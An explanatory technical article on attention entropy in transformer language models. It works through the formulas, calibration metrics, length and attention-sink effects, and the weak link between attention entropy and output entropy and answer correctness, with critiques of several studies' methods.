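# Attention entropy as a signal of language-model confidence, and how it varies with model size and task type

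## Attention, entropy and confidence in a language model

Attention entropy measures how widely a language model spreads its attention over the text so far. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, neural networks in which attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones. At each word, a head gives every word so far a weight, and the weights add up to one. Attention entropy is low when one word gets almost all the weight and high when the weight is spread over many words. Some researchers treat low entropy as a sign of confidence and use it to predict whether the model's answer is right. Whether that interpretation is sound depends on what the weights do inside the model and on what "confidence" means.

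### One sentence through a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. Most later language models keep only the decoder. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this design as the standard behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, though OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 or GPT-5.

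*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) has a convenient example to trace through such a model: "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". At this point, "it" could refer to the chicken, which was too tired, or the road, which was too wide.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If each word here is one token, the text has eight, though a real tokeniser might split "didn't". The model then looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 numbers, according to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026). To account for word order, models either add position information to these vectors or build it into the attention step.

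The vectors now pass through a stack of layers, 28 of them in Qwen3-1.7B and 96 in the largest version of GPT-3. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which work in parallel, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Both read the token's current vector and add their output to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers that does no processing itself. Only the attention heads move information between tokens. Without them, the model would have to predict what follows "it" from the word "it" alone.

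Take one head at the position of "it". From the vector for "it" the head computes a query, and from each visible token's vector it computes a key and a value. All three are shorter vectors, which the head obtains by multiplying by matrices that the model learned in training. The query says, roughly, what kind of information this position needs; the keys determine which tokens match; the values hold what the head will copy. Setting aside normalisation and position, as *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) does, the head's work at position $i$ comes to three steps:

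$$s_j=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_m}},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_j v_j$$

The scores $s_j$ are the attention logits. Each is the dot product of the query and one key (multiply matching entries, then add), divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. If the entries of both vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d$. With $d=64$, as in the model built by Vaswani and colleagues, undivided scores would typically be about 8 away from zero. They divided by $\sqrt{d}$ because they suspected that scores that large would leave almost no signal for training.

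The middle step is the softmax, which turns the logits into attention weights. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the order the same but raises the top token's weight to 0.87. So the sharpness of the attention depends on the size of the logits as well as their ranking.

The sums run only over tokens up to position $i$ because of the causal mask. When the model processes a whole text at once, it sets the logits of all later tokens to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. So "Chicken" can attend only to "The" and itself, while "It" can attend to all eight tokens.

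Finally, the head adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the head at "it" gives high weight to both "chicken" and "road", so the output draws mostly on those two. Another matrix converts this sum to the right length, and the head adds the result to the residual stream at "it". Elhage and colleagues point out that the choice of which tokens a head reads from is separable from what it copies out of them, and attention weights describe only that choice.

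After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "it" by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A second softmax turns these scores into the next-token distribution. Here, "was" would probably get a large share of the probability. The model picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

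### Shannon entropy

A forward pass therefore produces two kinds of probability distribution, one over earlier tokens at every head and one over the vocabulary at the end. Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory, condenses the spread of any such distribution into one number:

$$H=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j$$

Terms with $p_j=0$ count as zero. With the natural logarithm, entropy is measured in nats; dividing by $\ln 2\approx 0.693$ converts nats to bits. Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when all $n$ outcomes are equally likely.

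If a head at "it" gives each of the eight tokens a weight of 1/8, its entropy is $\ln 8$, about 2.08 nats or exactly 3 bits. If it instead gives 0.93 to "chicken" and 0.01 to each of the other seven, the entropy falls to 0.39 nats, or 0.56 bits. The entropy would be the same if the 0.93 had gone to "The", because it depends only on the sizes of the weights.

Applying the formula to the next-token distribution gives output entropy. Its maximum is about 11.9 nats for a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, compared with 2.08 nats for attention entropy at the eighth token.

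### Four meanings of "confidence"

Someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. Its confidence could be any of four things.

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the next token. After "The capital of Australia is", it might assign "Canberra" a probability of 0.8. Output entropy measures how spread out the whole next-token distribution is, and researchers commonly read a low value as confidence. But entropy can also be high because several continuations are acceptable, such as "Canberra", "the" and "located". A model that divides its probability among them may still be confident about the city.

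The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, each conditional on everything before it (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). If ten tokens each have a probability of 0.95, the answer's probability is about 0.60. Long answers therefore have low probabilities merely because they are long, so many researchers use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which is 0.95 in this example.

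Both numbers depend heavily on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only what preceded it, using five open models and four question-answering datasets. The per-token score averaged 0.149 when the answers followed the bare question. It averaged 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had produced them, which asked for a best guess and its probability. A confidence score for an answer therefore means little without the prompt.

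A model can also state its confidence in words, as in "I am 80% sure". That sentence is generated text, and nothing in the architecture forces the 80% to match the model's underlying probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that one of these two measures can be reliable while the other is not.

The remaining meaning of "confidence" is the chance that the answer is right. Users usually care about this, but measuring it requires grading many answers, not inspecting a single output. A model can give "Sydney" a probability of 0.99 when asked for the capital of Australia, even though the capital is Canberra. It helps to use "confidence" only for how probable an answer is according to the model or a score computed from it, and to call the chance that the answer is right "correctness".

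Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, reports a case where token-level and answer-level measures disagreed. A half-billion-parameter Qwen model answered a multiple-choice question with "D", with an output entropy of 0.000 bits. Five random samples for the same question gave D, A, B, D and C, and the right answer was B. The example shows why the level of measurement matters, but the two results are hard to reconcile, because if "D" really had nearly all the probability, almost every sample should have been "D". Mudgal also used only 20 to 50 questions per model and dataset, so the paper's broader claim that output entropy is useless in models this small needs better evidence.

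### How to score a confidence signal

A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies: among answers that get 0.7, 70% are right. The standard summary of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers $n_b$ in it:

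$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_b-\mathrm{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives ten answers with 0.9 confidence, of which seven are right, and ten with 0.6 confidence, of which six are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is their average, 0.1.

A confidence score can have a low ECE without being useful. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that a model that reports 0.7 every time and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to tell which answers to distrust.

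AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does the model that always reports 0.7, because every pair is a tie.

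AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged but may change ECE a great deal. AUROC can therefore show whether a change of measurement has reordered the scores or only inflated them. In Kim and Kang's experiment, changing the prompt raised the token score's average AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757, so it had reordered the answers. The models' stated confidence in the same answers had an AUROC of 0.702, between the token score's two values.

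Attention entropy is measured in nats and is not a probability, so calibration does not apply to a raw value such as 1.3. AUROC can measure whether right answers tend to have lower entropy than wrong ones, if the sign is reversed so that low entropy ranks high.

Researchers turn attention entropy into a probability with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's internal quantities. A model with 28 layers of 16 heads has 448 attention entropies at each position. A probe could take the 448 values at the last token of a question, learn a weight for each from a few thousand graded answers, and output a probability that the model's answer is right. It needs to be tested on questions outside the training set, because with 448 inputs it can easily fit chance patterns in the training data. Success on new questions shows that the entropies carry information about correctness,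 but not that the model uses that information.

Probes can work before a model starts generating its answer. Those in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* read the model's single pass over the prompt.

### Does the spread of attention show how sure the model is?

One practical reason to look for a confidence signal inside the model is that its output probabilities may be unreliable. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and please human raters, tend to worsen the calibration of these probabilities even when accuracy improves. They also checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

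Attention entropy is a natural candidate for a confidence signal. If a spread-out next-token distribution means that the model is uncertain about what comes next, a spread-out attention distribution might mean that it is uncertain about where the relevant information is. Attention weights form a probability distribution at every head and position, so anyone with access to the model's internals can compute their entropy without extra sampling. *When Context Misleads* (2026) computes it for each head and layer, at a single word, to compare how GPT-2 and EuroLLM models process passages that differ in coherence.

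The analogy between attention weights and next-token probabilities is imperfect. When a model samples its next token, a probability of 0.5 is the chance that it draws that token. An attention head combines token values instead of choosing one, so a weight of 0.5 is the proportion of that token's value in the mixture. In *Attention in Natural Language Processing*, Galassi, Lippi and Torroni (2019) describe the weights as measures of relevance but caution that attention is not a reliable explanation of what a network does.

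In the chicken sentence, a head that divides its weight equally between "chicken" and "road" has an entropy of 0.69 nats, which one could call uncertainty about what "it" refers to. But "was" can follow with either referent, so the model may be almost certain of its next word even though the head's attention is spread out. How often attention entropy and uncertainty about the output go together in real models is an open question, as is whether either one tracks correct answers.

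## How attention entropy is computed

Computing the entropy of one attention head at one token takes a line of arithmetic, but a model produces many of these values. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers of 32 heads, produces 1,152 per token, or about 346,000 for a 300-token text. Researchers reduce these values to a few numbers in different ways, and some of the results share a name but measure different things.

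### One head at one position

Let $a^{(l,h)}_{t,j}$ be the attention weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to token $j$ when the model processes position $t$. The attention entropy is

$$H^{(l,h)}_t=-\sum_{j=1}^{t}a^{(l,h)}_{t,j}\,\ln a^{(l,h)}_{t,j}$$

The causal mask leaves $t$ visible tokens, so the entropy is at most $\ln t$. When only one head matters, the notation $H_t$ and $a_j$ is enough.

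Three variants are simple functions of $H_t$ and $t$:

$$N_t=e^{H_t},\qquad \tilde H_t=\frac{H_t}{\ln t},\qquad D_t=\ln t-H_t$$

$N_t$ is the effective number of positions. A head that divides its weight equally among $k$ tokens has an entropy of $\ln k$, so it has $k$ effective positions. Anson, Wang and Aitchison (2025), in *Scale-invariant attention*, likewise treat entropy as roughly the logarithm of the number of tokens that a head attends to. Converting entropy to effective positions makes values easier to picture, but the order of converting and averaging matters. If one head has 1 effective position and another has 100, their average entropy is 2.30 nats, which converts to 10 effective positions, whereas the average of 1 and 100 is 50.5.

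$\tilde H_t$ is the normalised attention entropy, which runs from 0 to 1 and is undefined at the first position, where $\ln t=0$. $D_t$, the divergence from uniform, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the head's weights and equal weights of $1/t$. It is 0 for evenly spread attention and grows as attention concentrates, whereas entropy falls. At any one position, all three variants rank heads in the same order as $H_t$ (reversed for $D_t$), so the rankings can differ only when comparing across positions.

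The order-2 Rényi entropy is a different measure of spread:

$$R_t=-\ln\sum_{j=1}^{t}a_j^2$$

The sum of squares is the probability that two random draws from the attention weights pick the same token. Squaring makes small weights almost vanish, so $R_t$ depends mainly on the largest ones. $R_t$ equals $H_t$ when a head spreads its weight evenly over some set of tokens and is lower otherwise. For the head that gave 0.93 of its weight to "chicken", the order-2 entropy is 0.14 nats and the Shannon entropy is 0.39 nats.

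Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, chose this version because of its link to the softmax. If the attention logit of token $j$ rises slightly, its weight rises at the rate $a_j(1-a_j)$. Adding these rates over all visible tokens gives

$$\sum_j a_j(1-a_j)=1-\sum_j a_j^2=1-e^{-R_t}$$

$R_t$ therefore determines the total sensitivity of the attention weights to small changes in their own logits. This total is 0 for a head that puts all its weight on one token and $1-1/t$ for a head that spreads it evenly over $t$ tokens. Ostmeier and colleagues use this total, $1-e^{-R_t}$, as the input to their correctness score. It compresses the differences between diffuse heads, so uniform attention gives 0.9 over 10 tokens and 0.999 over 1,000.

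### Longer texts and the ceiling

The maximum entropy at position $t$ is $\ln t$, which is 2.08 nats at position 8, 6.91 at position 1,000 and 11.51 at position 100,000. An entropy of 2 nats therefore means nearly uniform attention at position 8 and fairly concentrated attention at position 1,000.

A higher ceiling does not by itself force entropy up. What usually raises it is the softmax, which gives every visible token a positive weight. Each new token takes a small share, and thousands of small shares add up. A simple model shows how fast this goes. Entropy can be rewritten in terms of the logits $s_j$ as

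$$H_t=\ln\Bigl(\sum_j e^{s_j}\Bigr)-\sum_j a_j s_j$$

Suppose the logits are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, an idealisation that Anson and colleagues also use. For large $t$, the first term is close to $\ln t+\sigma^2/2$ and the second to $\sigma^2$, so

$$H_t\approx\ln t-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

The entropy of such a head rises with the maximum but stays a fixed amount below it, so the head's effective number of positions grows in proportion to the length of the text.

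A selective head, at the other extreme, always attends only to the same eight relevant tokens. The table compares it with a diffuse head whose logits are random with $\sigma=1$.

| Measure | Selective, 1,000 tokens | Selective, 100,000 tokens | Diffuse, 1,000 tokens | Diffuse, 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy (nats) | 2.08 | 2.08 | 6.41 | 11.01 |
| Effective positions | 8 | 8 | about 610 | about 61,000 |
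| Normalised entropy | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Divergence from uniform (nats) | 4.83 | 9.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each head behaves the same way at both lengths, but no measure stays constant for both heads. Raw entropy is steady only for the selective head, and the divergence is steady only for the diffuse head. Normalised entropy changes for both, in opposite directions. Dividing by $\ln t$ puts values on a common scale, but a study that compares short and long texts still has to check whether length explains its result.

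Real heads cover most of the range between these extremes. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) plots entropy against position for the 704 heads of a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Some heads settled near 1 and others near 10. The average over heads began to rise sharply at about the length where the model's predictions began to fail, somewhat beyond its training length of 2,048 tokens. High entropy in a very long text may therefore occur because the text exceeds the model's training length.

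Normalisation is still useful for comparing models that read inputs of different sizes. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) finds near-uniform attention in models built for tables, with normalised entropy of 70–99%, compared with 16–62% in the language model Qwen3-4B. Raw entropy would also have reflected differences in the number of tokens or table rows.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried several corrections in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*. They sorted the tokens of a model's written solutions by attention entropy to see which ones help it learn from maths problems. Their default score is normalised entropy, and they rank tokens within each response, so tokens from a long response are never compared with tokens from a short one. One alternative keeps only the first 256 visible positions and rescales their weights to sum to one, which fixes the ceiling at $\ln 256$,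 or 5.55 nats. Another keeps only the $k$ largest weights.

Under all of these definitions, high-entropy tokens needed more positions than low-entropy tokens to accumulate the same share of attention. They also drew on more distant text under some definitions but not others. This is good evidence that entropy measures how concentrated attention is, but entropy is not a reliable indicator of how far away the attended text is.

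### Adding up over positions and layers

A sum over positions is much more sensitive to length than an average. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Neural Activation Patterns Across Language Model Architectures*, average over all $M$ heads in the model but add up the positions:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{l,h}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H^{(l,h)}_t$$

For a model with a causal mask, the maximum of this score is $\ln 1+\ln 2+\dots+\ln T$, or $\ln T!$. This is 15.1 for a 10-token prompt, 42.3 for 20 tokens and 110.3 for 40, so doubling the prompt more than doubles the maximum. Dividing by $T$ gives 1.51, 2.12 and 2.76, so the maximum still rises with prompt length, but far more slowly.

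Moghadasi and Ghaderi report an average attention entropy of 195.66 for maths prompts, 94.11 for code and 47.03 for scientific explanations, and they take the maths figure as a sign of the computational complexity of mathematics. A single attention distribution would need about $10^{85}$ visible tokens to have an entropy of 195.66 nats, so the figure is a total over many distributions. The sample prompts also differ in length. "If a train travels 60 mph for 2.5 hours, how far?" is several times as long as "Explain photosynthesis," and that difference alone would push the ranking in the direction they found.

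The reported entropy scores are also too large for the prompts listed. The model Phi-1 scores 231.94 on maths. Even with uniform attention at every head, that score would require a prompt of at least 71 tokens, but the longer of the two listed maths prompts has eleven words. Either the real prompts were longer or the calculation differed from the printed formula.

The same sum has a higher maximum in models without a causal mask. In BERT, an encoder in which every token can attend to every other, the maximum for 20 tokens is $20\ln 20$, or 59.9, compared with 42.3 for a decoder. This could explain part of the gap the paper reports between BERT (125.58) and the five decoders (77.47 on average).

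Summing entropy over layers causes a similar problem when models differ in depth. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) averages entropy over positions and heads, then sums it over layers. This causes no problem when tracking one model through training, because its number of layers does not change. But a 64-layer model would score twice as high as a 32-layer model whose heads were equally concentrated.

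### Averaging the weights or the entropies

Suppose one head gives all its weight to "chicken" and another gives all its weight to "road". Each has an entropy of 0, so their average entropy is 0. If a researcher averages the attention weights first, the combined map gives 0.5 to each word, and its entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, which comes entirely from the difference between the two heads.

The entropy of an averaged attention map is never lower than the average of the individual heads' entropies. The gap, which measures how differently the heads distribute their weight, can be large. If 32 heads each put all their weight on a different token, each head has an entropy of zero, but the averaged map has an entropy of $\ln 32$, or 3.47 nats.

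Li and colleagues average the attention weights of all heads in a layer before they compute entropy. They describe their high-entropy tokens as gathering diffuse support from many positions. That is a fair description of the layer as a whole, but the individual heads could either be spreading their attention widely or each be focusing on a different token. The difference matters to anyone who interprets entropy as hesitation, and only computing entropy separately for each head can reveal it.

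A fairness study, *Should We Attend More or Less?* (2023), also averages heads first and then applies a second softmax to the result, following an earlier paper. The second softmax is unnecessary because the averaged weights already sum to one, and it makes almost any set of weights nearly uniform. With 20 tokens, putting all the weight on one token should give an entropy of 0. After the second softmax, that token's weight is 0.125 and the entropy is 2.95 nats, close to the maximum of 3.00. Every possible attention pattern over those 20 tokens has an entropy between these two values, so a small difference in entropy may reflect a large difference in the original weights.

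*Value Residual Learning* (2024) uses "attention entropy" for a different quantity, the entropy of a single distribution of token importance over the whole sequence. Suppose a token's importance is the total attention it receives. In a head where every token attends only to itself, the per-position attention entropy is 0 everywhere, but the entropy of importance is at its maximum because all tokens are equally important.

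### One heavy token among a thousand

Many heads place most of their weight on an attention sink, a token that attracts attention regardless of the text's content, and this changes what entropy measures. The sink is usually the first token, and the pattern emerges in training. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models.

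Take a head at position 1,000 that gives 0.9 to the first token and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other 999. Each of those gets about 0.0001. The entropy is

$$H=-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{999}\approx 0.095+0.921=1.02\text{ nats}$$

That entropy is equivalent to 2.8 effective positions and is 15% of the ceiling, so most people would call this head focused. The sum of squared weights is 0.81001, so the order-2 Rényi entropy is 0.21 nats. Removing the first token and dividing the other weights by 0.1, so that they sum to one again, gives a uniform distribution over 999 tokens, which is as unfocused as attention can be.

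| Measure | All 1,000 tokens | First token removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy (nats) | 1.02 | 6.91 |
| Order-2 Rényi entropy (nats) | 0.21 | 6.91 |
| Effective positions | 2.8 | 999 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.15 | 1 |
| Divergence from uniform (nats) | 5.89 | 0 |

The two columns fit together through an identity. Write $w$ for the first token's weight and $H'$ for the entropy of the other tokens after rescaling. Then

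$$H=\underbrace{-w\ln w-(1-w)\ln(1-w)}_{\text{first token or not}}+(1-w)\,H'$$

In the example, this is $0.325+0.1\times 6.91=1.02$ nats. If the head had instead put the whole remaining 0.1 on one relevant word, $H'$ would be 0 and the total would be 0.33 nats. Because $H'$ is weighted by 0.1, the 6.91-nat difference between spreading attention across the text and focusing it on the relevant word shrinks to 0.69 nats in the total.

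The order-2 version shrinks it further, from 0.211 nats to 0.198. Order-2 entropy also ranks heads differently from Shannon entropy. A head that splits its weight evenly between two tokens has 0.69 nats on either measure, so it is more concentrated than the head in the example by Shannon entropy (1.02 nats in the example) but more spread out by order-2 entropy (0.21).

Raw entropy can also change when only the weight on the first token, $w$, changes and the relative attention among the other tokens stays the same. If $w$ rises from 0.9 to 0.95 and the remaining attention stays uniform, the entropy drops from 1.02 to 0.54 nats. This drop comes from the extra weight on the first token, but from the two values alone, it could be mistaken for the head focusing on fewer tokens in the text.

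Attention heads that give much of their attention to the first token are easy to find in real models. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Cirone (2026) plotted the attention weights of two randomly selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. The first token received a large amount of the attention but contributed very little to the output.

### Dropping a token and renormalising

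The usual remedy, as in the example, is to leave out the first token, divide the remaining weights by $1-w$, and compute the entropy of the result. The maximum entropy is then $\ln(t-1)$.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) offers a justification. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, attention to it adds almost nothing to the head's output, which is then approximately $1-w$ times the mixture given by the renormalised weights. On this account, $1-w$ scales the output and the renormalised weights determine its content. However, when Cunningham and Cirone scaled down the first token's value vector in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's predictions got steadily worse, so the token does contribute something.

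After renormalising, a head that gives 0.999 of its attention to the first token counts as much in an average over heads as one that puts all its attention on the text, because the remaining 0.001 is rescaled into a full distribution with its own entropy. Reporting $w$ next to $H'$ solves this problem by showing how much attention $H'$ describes, and weighting each head's $H'$ by $1-w$ also solves it.

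It also matters which token is removed. In some models, the first token is a special marker added to the start of every text. In others, it is a word or word piece from the prompt, which may carry meaning. Sinks can also occur at other positions, and removing the first token would leave those in place. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) uses raw entropy because it is near zero whichever position takes the weight, so it can detect sinks that move. In their tests of token importance, Cunningham and Cirone identified sinks by similarity instead of position, setting aside any token whose vector pointed in almost the same direction as the start marker's (a cosine similarity above 0.95).

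*When Context Misleads*, which studies attention from the Dutch words for "again" and "too" to the preceding story, drops a different token. It removes each word's attention to itself and renormalises the rest. This suits a study of what a word retrieves from earlier text, but the formula still includes the first token, so a difference in entropy between two stories could come from a change in $w$.

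### What a study has to report

Attention entropy varies with depth, so a study has to state which layers it measures. Wang and colleagues found that heads in lower layers were more dispersed than those in higher ones, with some exceptions. Entropy also fell with depth in the self-attention models that *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) examined. An average over late layers therefore tends to be lower than one over the whole model. *S³* (2026), a method for making reasoning models more efficient, uses only the last four layers of Qwen3-4B, where the base model averages 0.87 nats over seven sets of maths problems. That figure is not comparable with a whole-model average from another paper. A study also has to state which heads it includes and whether it averages their weights or their entropies.

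The next choice is which tokens to average over. Ostmeier and colleagues average over the question, the reasoning and the answer separately. In their experiments on HotpotQA, a set of questions that come with supporting passages, Qwen3-8B's prompts averaged 1,242 tokens, its reasoning 291 and its answers 8, so the answer would count for about 0.5% of an average over the whole text. They also tried the minimum and maximum over tokens, and neither predicted correctness better than the mean.

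The order of operations also matters when normalising entropy. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) averages entropy over all image patches and then divides by the logarithm of the number of patches. This works because every patch attends to the same number of patches. In a language model with a causal mask, the number of visible tokens changes at every position, so each entropy must be divided by its own maximum, the logarithm of the number of visible tokens, before averaging.

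Entropy values depend on the base of the logarithm. *When Context Misleads* uses bits and *S³* uses nats, and the same entropy is 1.44 times as large in bits. Wang and colleagues write "log" without a base. The base matters for their most diffuse heads because a value of 10 requires at least 22,027 visible tokens in nats but only 1,024 in bits.

Fast attention software often computes the output without returning the attention weights, so *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* recomputes the softmax from the model's own queries and keys. This recomputation has to match the model's scaling, position information and mask exactly, or the entropy will be that of a distribution the model never used.

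*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* is a good example of clear reporting. It gives raw values in nats for every layer, head and retained position, and notes that its two kinds of model have different maximum entropies because they attend over inputs of different lengths. A complete description for a language model can fit in one sentence, such as "For each of the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B at every answer token, we dropped the first token, renormalised the other weights, computed Shannon entropy in nats, divided it by $\ln(t-1)$, and then averaged over the answer."

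## Attention entropy and uncertainty about the next token

Attention entropy describes how many positions a head draws on, while output entropy describes how many next tokens remain plausible. Treating low attention entropy as confidence assumes that the two rise and fall together. If they did so perfectly, attention entropy would be redundant, since the output distribution is easier to obtain. If they are mostly unrelated, attention entropy may still help predict correct answers, but not because it measures how sure the model is of its next token.

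### Two constructed cases

A head's attention entropy can change without changing the next-token distribution. Suppose a head divides its attention among four tokens that have the same value vector $v$. Because the weights add up to one, its output is $v$ whatever the weights are. The entropy is 0 if one token gets all the weight and 1.39 nats if the weights are equal, but the rest of the model receives the same input either way.

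A head can produce the same output at different attention entropies even when the value vectors differ. For example, three tokens might have the single-number values 0, 1 and 2. The output is 1 whether the head puts all its weight on the middle token, equal weight on all three, or half its weight on each of the outer two. The attention entropies are 0, 1.10 and 0.69 nats, respectively.

Long texts always leave room for such changes, as Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019). Let a head have $t$ visible tokens and value vectors of $d$ numbers, and change each weight $a_j$ by a small amount $b_j$. The head's output and the sum of its weights both stay the same if

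$$\sum_{j=1}^{t} b_j v_j=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{j=1}^{t} b_j=0$$

These are $d+1$ linear equations in $t$ unknowns, so they have infinitely many solutions whenever $t>d+1$. The softmax makes every weight positive, so a small enough change keeps all of them positive. With $d=64$ and 1,000 tokens, there are at least 935 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output.

How much the weights can change depends on their initial values. If one token has almost all the weight, the weights on the others can barely decrease, so the possible change may be tiny. The proof also concerns weights that would have produced the same output, not the weights that a trained model computes. It therefore shows that attention entropy does not determine output entropy, but the two could still be correlated in practice.

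In the opposite case, attention is concentrated on one token but the next token is highly uncertain. For example, a prompt might ask for a random digit from 0 to 9, and every head might put nearly all its weight on "digit". Attention entropy would be close to 0 in every head, but a model that follows the instruction would give all ten digits equal probability, because the word "digit" doesn't determine which one comes next.

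Attention can also be spread out because many tokens support the same continuation. If a passage names Canberra as Australia's capital ten times, a head that divides its weight evenly over the ten mentions has an entropy of 2.30 nats, but the model may be almost certain to write "Canberra". Spread-out attention should accompany an uncertain output mainly when the attended tokens favour different continuations.

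### Summarisation models that copy

The clearest evidence that attention entropy and output entropy rise together comes from PEGASUS and BART, two encoder-decoder summarisation models. Their decoders attend to the summary so far and, separately, to the source article through cross-attention. In *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty*, Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020) compared cross-attention with output entropy on two news datasets, CNN/Daily Mail, whose summaries mostly reuse the article's wording, and XSum, whose summaries mostly rephrase it.

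For each generated token, the researchers summed the cross-attention weights over all heads and layers. They discarded the 5% of source tokens that most often drew heavy attention, because such tokens are often full stops or end markers. They computed output entropy over only the most probable tokens that together held 95% of the probability. They then grouped the generated tokens by output entropy and averaged the attention entropy within each group.

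Attention entropy was lowest when output entropy was between 0 and 0.5, and it rose as output entropy increased. It levelled off above an output entropy of about 1.5, except for BART on CNN/Daily Mail, where it kept rising.

Copying is a plausible explanation for why attention entropy and output entropy are low together. On CNN/Daily Mail, the median output entropy was 0.95 when the model produced a pair of words that occurs in the article and 2.27 when the pair was new. When output entropy was low, much of the attention went to places in the article that contained the word just written or the word about to be written. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model uses the previous word to find its place in the article and then copies the word that follows. For example, a model copying "16 felony counts" needs to attend to only one spot in the article and has one plausible continuation at each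 step, so both entropies are low. Xu and colleagues add that the concentrated attention probably doesn't cause the low output entropy.

Averaging within buckets makes the relationship look tighter than it is for individual tokens. Suppose two quantities have a correlation of only 0.2 over 10,000 tokens. If we sort the tokens into ten equal buckets by one quantity and average the other in each bucket, the ten resulting points have a correlation of about 0.99, because averaging 1,000 tokens removes nearly all the scatter. Xu and colleagues show bucket averages, so their result shows a trend but doesn't show how well attention entropy predicts output entropy at a single token.

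### A weak negative correlation in mathematical reasoning

Li and colleagues compared attention entropy with output entropy token by token in the mathematical solutions they had sorted by attention entropy. Over 97,995 response tokens, normalised attention entropy in layer 20 of a Qwen3 model had a correlation of −0.19 with output entropy, so a straight-line fit would explain less than 4% of the variance. Tokens with more diffuse attention had slightly lower output entropy, which is the opposite of what the confidence interpretation predicts.

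They then split each response at its median on both measures, which gives four groups of tokens.

| | Low attention entropy | High attention entropy |
|---|---|---|
| **Low output entropy** | "need", "number", "equation", "because" | "simple", "possible", "divide", "minus" |
| **High output entropy** | "Maybe", "Wait", "First", "Then" | "frac", "sqrt", "theta", "However" |

The mixed groups are the informative ones. When the model wrote "Wait", it could have continued in many other ways, yet its attention was concentrated on few positions. The opposite happened with "divide", where the choice was nearly settled but attention was spread over much of the earlier text. Tokens such as "frac" and "sqrt", the typesetting commands for fractions and roots, had high values of both. These examples don't show how often each combination occurs, but if both quantities followed a normal distribution, a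 correlation of −0.19 would put about 56% of tokens in the two mixed groups, so such cases are unlikely to be rare.

In an algebra solution that Li and colleagues plot, attention entropy and output entropy also peaked at different points. Attention entropy was high while the model set up the problem and lower during routine calculation. Output entropy was high where the model made a mistake, writing the letter "e" in "x-2=e".

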